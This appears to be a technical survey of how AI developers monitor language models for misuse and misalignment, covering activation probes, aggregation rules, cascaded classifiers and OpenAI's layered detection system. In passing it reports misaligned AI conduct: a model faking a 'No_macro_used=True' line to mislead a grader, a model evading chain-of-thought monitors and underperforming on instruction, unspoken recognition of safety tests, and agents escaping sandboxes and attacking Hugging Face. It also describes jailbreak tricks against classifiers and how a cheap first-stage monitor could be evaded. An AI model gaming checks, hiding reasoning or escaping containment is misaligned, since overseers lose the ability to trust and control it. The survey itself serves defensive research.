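An engineer working offline can change one thing about a conversation and run it again. When Mallagundla and Patel replaced a passage in their test answers with another on the same topic, the detectors' scores did not change, which suggests that the detectors were responding to each passage's content. Reordering the passages lowered one type of detector's score by as much as 5 points. Every training answer had covered its topics in the same order as the prompt, and this detector had access to the whole prompt, so it had probably learned to rely on the order. Live traffic would not have shown whether a detector relied on content or order, because users rarely repeat a request with one detail changed. Investigators can also run a new monitor over an old incident, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

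Offline work also leaves time for methods that are far too slow for a live service. One is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which puts an activation into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The second, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

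‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. The copies first practised on text summaries by another Claude model, which was enough to account for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. By the end of training, they accounted for 60 to 80 percent.

Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider anything longer than that impractical.

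Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to use it. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but when the researchers changed this to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data. A live probe would have been little help here, because nobody would have thought to train one to detect whether the model took a user writing in English to be Russian.

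However, the descriptions often contain false details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, general statements about a text's topic were correct about 64 percent of the time, and specific ones only 24 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and confirm them with other methods.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers then rewrote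 the prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. The share fell or stayed the same on every one, although some differences were small enough to be chance.

These comparisons show that the measure moves in the right direction, but they don't show how likely it is that the model has recognised a test. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because it sampled 50 random tokens out of several thousand and often missed the relevant passage.

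### The decline of written reasoning as a guide

The gap between what a model represents and what it writes matters because developers have come to rely on the writing. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, or written steps, before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described this as a unique but imperfect opportunity. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (early 2026) described models' difficulty in controlling what they wrote there as reassuring.

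OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could control its chain of thought more than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, it could avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company was becoming less and less able to rely on such reading.

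Astra's design added to the concern because it uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through some of the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning therefore never appears in words. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited how much the model uses the technique.

During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model was told not to use macros in a program but used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in writing.

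All this makes activations more attractive to monitor, and OpenAI had already added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. But it doesn't show that monitoring activations can replace reading a model's written reasoning. In The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says there is still no good substitute for reading the chain of thought. A chain of thought can reveal a plan nobody expected, in words a person can follow, whereas a live probe only gives a score for one label chosen beforehand. The autoencoder can also reveal things nobody expected, but currently only offline.

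### Questions for each mode

| Question | Mode | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Should the server hold back this email or command? | Live | A replay would finish after the action |
| Should the model search for sources before answering? | Live | The decision has to come between the prompt and the first word |
| Are flagged requests rising this hour? | Live | Every request already has a score, even if the operator will delete its text |
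| How often are the alerts correct? | Offline | People or search tools need time to label the cases |
| Would a new probe have caught last month's incident? | Offline | The probe did not exist then, but the tokens may still do |
| Does the alert depend on one word? | Offline | An engineer can change the word and run the text again |
| Why does the model behave oddly on some prompts? | Offline | Nobody knows yet which label to monitor |
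| Has real traffic drifted away from the test data? | Both | Live scores reveal a change, and stored samples help to explain it |

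## Turning token-by-token readings into a decision

A monitor that scores every token of a 500-token answer produces 500 scores, but the server has to make one decision about the whole answer. An aggregation rule combines the scores into one, which the server compares with a threshold. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of probe. When Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts, a linear probe missed 99 percent of them under one rule and less than 2 percent under another.

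### Five rules applied to the same scores

Two invented answers are each 20 tokens long. In the harmful one, tokens 9 to 12 contain a dangerous instruction and score 0.8 each, while the rest score 0.1. In the harmless one, every token scores 0.1 except token 9, an ambiguous word that scores 0.9. The monitor flags any answer with an overall score above 0.6.

| Rule | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Result |
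|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.10 | 0.10 | Misses the harmful passage |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.24 | 0.14 | Misses the harmful passage |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.90 | Flags both answers |
| Highest exponential moving average | 0.76 | 0.50 | Right on both |
| Highest mean of four tokens in a row | 0.80 | 0.30 | Right on both |

The exponential moving average mixes each new score s with the running value E:

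E (new) = α × s + (1 − α) × E (old)

With α = 0.5, the running value in the harmful answer climbs from about 0.10 to 0.45, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.76 over the four harmful tokens. In the harmless answer, the single noisy token raises the running value to 0.50, and then it falls back.

A threshold of 0.2 would make the mean work in this example, but not for longer answers. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, the same four harmful tokens raise the mean from 0.1 to 0.1014, too small a change to detect.

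The maximum has the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1 percent chance of setting off the monitor, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance.

The last token is a better choice than the table suggests. Its activation can reflect the whole text through attention, and many probes read only that token. But this works only if the model still represents the harmful passage when it reaches the end. How well moving averages and windows work depends on their settings. A window of 50 tokens would dilute the signal from a four-token passage, while two noisy tokens close together could trigger a false alarm with a window of four.

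All five rules suit live monitoring, since the server only has to keep a running total, a maximum or the last few scores. They differ in whether an alert can disappear. Once a maximum crosses the threshold, it stays above it, while a mean can cross at token 50 and drop back below by token 500. If the score can fall, an operator who stops answers as soon as it crosses the threshold would stop some that would have passed at the end.

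### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a request to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses closely resembles a request for help with an attack. They trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, and tested them on several kinds of data that differed from the training set. To make long harmless prompts, they added whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, bringing the average length above 900,000 tokens. They made long harmful prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

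One of their baselines was an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count. A small network first turns the activation at token j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe then uses two learned vectors, q and v, to give the token a weight a_j = exp(q·y_j) and a value s_j = v·y_j. Its score is the weighted average

Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j

where both sums run over all the tokens. In practice, the probe adds up several such scores, called heads, each with its own q and v.

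Even with a weighted average, a short harmful passage can still have little effect on the score of a long prompt. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens, each with 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. These tokens have 75 percent of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, enough to dominate the score, but only 0.3 percent in a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to prevent this. It drops the weights and takes the highest value that each head k finds anywhere in the prompt:

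score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j)

Extra harmless text can never lower this score, but it can raise it. Their compromise was to compute the attention probe's weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keep the highest result:

score = max over t of (Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j), with j running from t − 9 to t

The table gives error rates in percent for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to judge the same requests. The weighted error gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. The weighted error also includes test sets not shown here.

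| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Attention in rolling windows | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
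| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |

The results on long prompts match the invented example. Averaging missed nearly all the attacks, while taking the maximum over single tokens, or over a short moving average, raised many false alarms. Adding heads made MultiMax worse, because each head adds another chance of a high score. A version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts. The rolling windows kept the rates of missed attacks and false alarms on long prompts at about 3 percent or below.

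Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory. The difference between designs is unlikely to be due to luck. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This selection reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, whereas the best designs' errors were almost 4 points lower than the averaged linear probe's.

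They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search began with an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at ones much like MultiMax. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling windows. The search used some long prompts to score candidates, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts alone.

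The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini Flash. Which is more accurate depends on how errors are weighted. In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe, although the paper says that one of its probes outperformed all the language models. With an earlier weighting, which counted a missed attack as 1 instead of 5, the rolling-window probe had an error of 0.88 percent, against 1.32 for Flash and 0.94 for Pro. The probe missed 42 percent of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21 percent.

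Combining the probe with Flash gave better results than either alone. The combined system uses the probe's result when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that it had a lower error than Flash by itself at about one fiftieth of the cost. At its best setting, it sent 8 percent of requests to Flash according to the main text, or about 3 percent according to an appendix. The gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the researchers compared settings on the test data.

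A server can update even the attention probe one token at a time. For each head, it keeps the current average A and the total weight Z. When a token with weight a and value s arrives, the new average is

A + (a / (Z + a)) × (s − A)

If the running average A is 0.2 and the total weight so far, Z, is 9, a token with weight 1 and value 1.2 raises the average to 0.3. The rolling version also stores the last ten tokens' weights and values. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes only on complete prompts, so the reported error rates don't measure how well the probes would work partway through an answer.

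The rolling-window design is not always the best choice, either. The researchers also tested their probes on 12 other tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true or sorting news by topic, where the test data resembled the training data. The ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, the same as AlphaEvolve's designs, compared with 0.944 for a linear probe. An operator whose prompts are all short may not need rolling windows.

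### Extra computation for hard cases

The Gemini system sends doubtful cases to another model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an adjustable probe, a truncated polynomial classifier that starts with a linear probe and adds more complex terms only when the answer is still in doubt.

The extra terms let the classifier respond to combinations. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, one for weapons and one for step-by-step instructions. A history question about weapons gives (2, 0), a recipe for bread gives (0, 2), and a request for bomb-making instructions gives (1, 1). The last point is halfway between the other two, so any linear probe gives it the average of their scores and can't flag it without also flagging the history question or the recipe. Multiplying the two numbers solves this, because the product is 1 for the bomb request and 0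 for the other two.

A real activation has far too many such products to give each its own weight. With 2,560 dimensions, there are 6.6 million weights for pairs and 16.8 billion for triples. Oldfield and colleagues get the products indirectly, by raising dot products to a power:

score = b + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_kr (u_kr·z)^k

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, k runs from 2 to at most 5, and r runs from 1 to 64. In the two-number example, ((z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²) / 4 equals z₁z₂, so two squared dot products are enough. Each extra power adds about 164,000 weights for a model with 2,560 dimensions.

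The researchers fitted the linear probe and froze it, then trained the squared terms to improve its predictions, froze those, and continued up to the fifth power. The classifier can therefore stop after any of these stages and still give a usable prediction. With a cut-off of 0.1, it stops as soon as the estimated probability of harm is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. If the linear probe scores a prompt at 0.97, the classifier stops at that stage. For a prompt scored at 0.6, it adds the squared terms, and if these lower the score to 0.08, it stops and passes the prompt as harmless.

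They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial, all five orders | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
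| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

These are small gains, although Oldfield and colleagues found improvements of up to 10 percent in accuracy for some categories of harmful prompt. Stopping early often gave about the same F1 as using every term, with only slightly more computation on average than the linear probe. But the full classifier also takes little computation, since it runs once per prompt and needs under a million multiplications at 2,560 dimensions, far fewer than the language model uses for a single token. Stopping early would matter more on a server with hundreds of these classifiers.

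The linear probe on Gemma scored 97.83 on validation data but 88.03 on the test set. That drop of almost 10 points is far larger than what the extra terms recovered. The classifier also takes an average over the whole prompt as its input, which would dilute a short attack in a very long prompt before any of the terms are computed.

A polynomial lets an engineer calculate exactly how much each pair of activation entries contributed to the score, which an ordinary neural network does not. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the total was 18.11, and the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005 each. The explanation, though exact, is therefore spread across a huge number of pairs, and the entries in them have no names.

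### Rules that a person can read

Spanioli and David designed GateWatch so that its whole decision rule fits on one line. The rule combines yes/no readings of SAE features using the logical operations AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). For example, one GateWatch rule classifies a message as a human resources ticket if either of two features is active at the last token. One of these features responds to employment discrimination and related legal terms, according to its machine-written description.

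GateWatch applies an aggregation rule to each feature separately. For every feature in every layer, it records whether the feature fired at the last token, whether it fired anywhere, and whether it fired at least twice. The requirement of two firings protects against a single noisy token. This gives about two million yes/no inputs for Gemma-2-9B, so GateWatch ranks them by how differently they behave in the two classes:

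r = |P(input is yes, given a positive example) − P(input is yes, given a negative example)|

If a feature fires somewhere in 60 percent of spam messages and 5 percent of others, r is 0.55. GateWatch keeps the highest-ranked inputs and builds candidate rules by searching through logical formulas, training a network of logic gates, or converting a linear classifier into a circuit and removing the gates that contribute least. It then selects the small rule that is most accurate on validation data. A rule with five gates has at most six inputs and therefore at most 64 input combinations, so the server can store the answer for every combination in a single 64-bit number and look up the right one.

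Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 classification tasks, such as spam, toxicity, grammar and answers to science questions. Rules from the search method, limited to five gates, averaged 80.49 percent accuracy and used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates. A linear probe with access to all 16,384 features at one layer reached 81.66 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from the rules being 3.6 points less accurate than the probe to 1.3 points more accurate, so we can't tell from these tasks which is more accurate.

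The comparison favours GateWatch in one respect, because its rules could read every token in all 42 layers, while the full SAE probe read only the last token at layer 20. When limited to that same token and layer, GateWatch fell to 74.02 percent, 7.64 points behind the probe. Its accuracy therefore depends on choosing a few good features from the whole model. The simple logic applied to those features did not lower accuracy, since standard classifiers given the same features, including a neural network and a decision tree, scored between 80.39 and 80.61 percent.

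The rules work best when the label depends on what a text mentions. On 13 tasks of this kind, such as sentiment and spam, they beat the full SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that involve comparing statements or reasoning about them, they trailed by 5.58 points. Many requests a safety monitor must judge are closer to the second group, because a harmful request and a harmless one can mention the same things.

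The test in which 1,000 GateWatch monitors barely slowed the server measured speed, not accuracy, because many of the monitors were artificial copies with randomly chosen features. The accuracy figures come from fixed benchmarks, not live traffic. An engineer can also see exactly how a rule combines features without understanding what those features have to do with the task. For example, one GateWatch rule for judging whether a sentence answers a question used features whose descriptions mention intellectual property and emergency terminology.

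Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, avoid this problem by having people choose the concepts and write the rules. They call the concepts cognitive elements. Examples include making a threat, pretending to be human and telling someone to click on something. Their rule for phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving away information or access, is:

refuse if task:creating_content AND (directive:click OR directive:grant OR directive:personal_information)

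To train a monitor to detect one of these elements, a developer collects or generates hundreds of short examples. The developer then instructs the language model to revise each one while thinking about the element, and records the model's activations as it writes. This produced more accurate detectors than running the model over the unchanged examples. The activations recorded are the attention outputs from several layers, which gave an average detection rate of 95.5 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for MLP outputs. A single classifier covers all the elements and gives each token a separate probability for each one.

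An operator can change a GAVEL rule without training anything, and can share rules and example sentences with users of other models. They still have to train the classifier again for each model, because activations differ between models. GateWatch needs labelled examples for every new task, but it can reuse an existing SAE.

GAVEL's rules also depend on aggregation. An element counts as present if it appears on any token in a chosen window, and Rozenfeld and colleagues use the whole conversation as the window in most of their experiments. A user might ask the model to write a newsletter and, an hour later, ask how to change a setting in an email program. If the model replies "click on Settings", the conversation contains both content creation and an instruction to click, which satisfies the phishing rule. A shorter window would avoid this false alarm, but it could miss a scam that develops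 over many messages. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest that shorter or adaptive windows may work better for some behaviours.

### SAE features or raw activations

GateWatch gives up some accuracy relative to probes on raw activations in exchange for readable rules. On the same 24 tasks, ordinary logistic regression on the raw activation averaged 83.76 percent, against 81.66 for the full SAE probe, and did better on 21 of them. The comparison is fair because both probes read the last token at layer 20.

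Spanioli and David took the tasks and these baseline probes from a larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of input on 113 datasets. They expected SAE features to help most when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, because a probe could choose from a ready-made set of concepts. SAE probes did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes for harmful intent transferred less well to new kinds of prompt than linear probes on raw activations. The team announced in its report, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

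Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They found that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on raw activations when the operator had no computation to spare while the model was running. For operators who did, they recommended adding a description of the monitoring task to the text and then probing the model's activations.

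Aggregation may explain part of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's maximum over the tokens before training the probe. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the concept appeared anywhere. The maximum is much less useful for an entry of the raw activation, which takes a positive or negative value on every token. Comparisons that use only the last token remove this advantage of SAE features. But a raw probe can also detect a short passage if it scores each token and then combines the scores, as the Gemini probes do. A fair test would give both kinds of probe the same layers and tokens, and use the best aggregation rule for each.

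GateWatch's results do not provide that test. Its small rules were the most accurate of all the probes on 8 of the 24 tasks. In sorting support tickets, for example, they scored 76.67 percent against 70.79 for the best earlier probe. But the raw probes in that comparison could read only one token at one layer.

On current evidence, a raw probe is the better default for an operator who mainly wants accurate alerts. It needs no SAE, and it can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAE features are more useful when someone has to find out why the monitor raised an alert, or whether it has learned a shortcut. For instance, GateWatch's rule for telling clickbait from factual headlines includes a feature for punctuation marks and special characters, which a writer could easily change. An engineer could find that weakness by reading the rule, but not by reading the 3,584 weights of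 a raw probe. An operator can also use both methods, raising alerts with a raw probe and recording a few SAE features with each alert for whoever investigates.

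## Monitoring in stages in deployed systems

A probe adds almost no computation but usually makes too many mistakes to be the only basis for blocking answers. A separate language model that reads the conversation is often more accurate, but used alone it has to run on every request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that screening requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25 percent to the cost of running the service. In a cascade, the probe scores everything and the language model examines only what the probe passes on. Anthropic and OpenAI use this design, and Google DeepMind has tested it with its Gemini probes.

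### What a cascade costs and misses

The average cost of checking a conversation with a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + q × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first stage, c2 is the cost of the second and q is the share of conversations passed on. Suppose the second stage costs 100 units per conversation and receives 5 percent of them. If the first stage is a small language model costing 2 units, C = 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7. If it is a probe costing 0.1 units, C = 5.1. Either cascade is far cheaper than spending 100 units on every conversation. With the probe, nearly all the remaining cost comes from the second stage, so an operator who wants to save more has to pass on fewer conversations.

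A flag from the first stage only sends a conversation to the second stage, so the operator can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. But the second stage never checks a conversation that the first doesn't flag. If the first stage flags 95 of 100 bad conversations and the second detects 90 percent of those, the cascade catches about 86. Even a perfect second stage could not catch more than 95.

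One remedy is to send the second stage a random share s of the unflagged conversations as well. The cost becomes

C = c1 + (q + s × (1 − q)) × c2

With the probe above and s = 5 percent, the second stage examines 9.75 percent of conversations instead of 5, and the cost nearly doubles, from 5.1 to 9.85 units. The sample includes, on average, only 0.25 of the five bad conversations that the first stage missed.

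The sample is more useful for estimating how much the first stage misses. Each bad conversation found in a 5 percent sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. If the second stage finds three in a month, the first stage probably missed about 60, although with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. Even if the second stage finds none, the first stage could have missed about 60. The estimate leaves out bad conversations that the second stage fails to recognise.

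Sampling works better against an agent that misbehaves for a long time. If each stretch of the agent's work independently has a 5 percent chance of being sampled, and the agent misbehaves in 50 stretches, the second stage has a 92 percent chance of examining at least one of them.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the answer as the model wrote it. Neither used the model's activations. Anthropic trained both on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a written description of what the model may and may not discuss.

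Later in 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tried to get similar protection by reusing the guarded model's own computation. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that outside testers had used to get a harmful response from a model. The researchers compared detectors using a version of AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent.

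A linear probe that took the highest exponential moving average of its token scores did about as well as a dedicated classifier that used 2 percent as much compute as the guarded model. A probe on the average activation did worse than even the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6 percent as much. A copy of the guarded model's final layer, retrained as a detector on top of the shared earlier layers, did slightly better than a classifier that used 25 percent as much compute as the guarded model.

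They then put each low-compute detector in front of a classifier as large as the guarded model. With either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much compute as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier. This can happen because a cascade flags a prompt only if both stages do. The first stage screened out many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones that the large classifier would have caught.

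That advantage might not hold against a determined attacker. The testers who wrote the attacks were targeting other Claude models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who learned to keep the first stage's score low would never trigger the stronger classifier.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by offering outside testers bounties for breaking them. They began by fixing a weakness in the original pair of classifiers, neither of which saw the prompt and answer together. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces scattered through computer code, then tell the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. These tricks made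 the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74 percent to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent. But the gap between those two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's performance much less.

The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the pair, so they turned it into a cascade, then replaced the cascade's first stage with a probe. The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with each answer giving at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

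| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the cascade of two classifiers, the first stage used a substantial amount of compute. The small classifier needed about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so C = 0.33 × c2 + 0.10 × c2 = 0.43 × c2, and the first stage accounted for about 77 percent of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, mainly because a newer classifier with more efficient software had already cut compute by a factor of three. The cascade accounts for the remaining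 factor of about 1.8.

Using a probe as the first stage removes almost all of that stage's compute. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, so the total compute was close to 0.055 × c2.

**Training the probe** was harder than running it, because each label described a whole exchange and the probe had to score every token. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. The tokens in the opening appear once with each label, so ordinary training pushes their scores towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving the error at each token t a weight

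w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, before the sigmoid, and the sum runs over the positions j in the exchange. A position with an average of −4 gets less than a thousandth of the weight of one with an average of 3. The harmless opening therefore barely affects training, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average.

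The probe almost matched an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, when both had the same refusal rate on a public collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

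When the probe passes an exchange on, the system doesn't discard the probe's score. It computes

z (final) = 0.55 × z (probe) + 0.45 × z (classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue despite the probe's positive score. Combining them helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. In tests on the recorded attacks, the probe paired with the Haiku classifier did better than the Haiku classifier paired with a smaller classifier.

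From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring requests without acting on the results. The system would have refused 0.05 percent of them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 percent for the system Anthropic first described in 2025, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused a smaller share than the final one. The refusal rate does not measure how many refusals were correct.

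The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. No attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, we would expect 1.7 breaches, and testers would find one or none about half the time. At the original system's rate, they would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since testers learn from their failures. The tests therefore give little reason to think the probe made the system more secure, though they also gave no sign that it made the system less secure. Using automated tools and a lot of effort, skilled attackers outside the bounty programme eventually got answers to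 all the questions from the cascade of two classifiers.

*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, November 2026) reported that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI built its cascade mainly to catch its own models deceiving people, cheating on evaluations or acting without permission. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) divides the system into four layers. The table follows NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

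| Layer | What it examines | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's internal activity | A review by layer 1 |
| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | An investigation by layer 2 |
| 2. Investigating agents | Available transcripts of the agent's work, with tools for running code | A further investigation, or an alert to a person |
| 3. Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | An alert to a person |

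OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

Two of the most sensitive kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. One is frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The other is employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic or miss too much. For both kinds of traffic, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space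 in its context. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

Investigations then split by purpose. Security investigators look for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an agent escaping the isolated environment (sandbox) meant to contain it. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. For less sensitive work that skips layer 3, a security investigator in layer 2 can alert a person directly.

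The system's best-documented success came in September 2026, when it caught a model in a training run that had exploited a fault in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the probes are not used in frontier training runs, so this case supports the use of the reviewer and investigators but not activation monitoring.

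OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face through the expanded system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and nobody has published an independent check. The result is also for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed compared with the reviewer and investigators.

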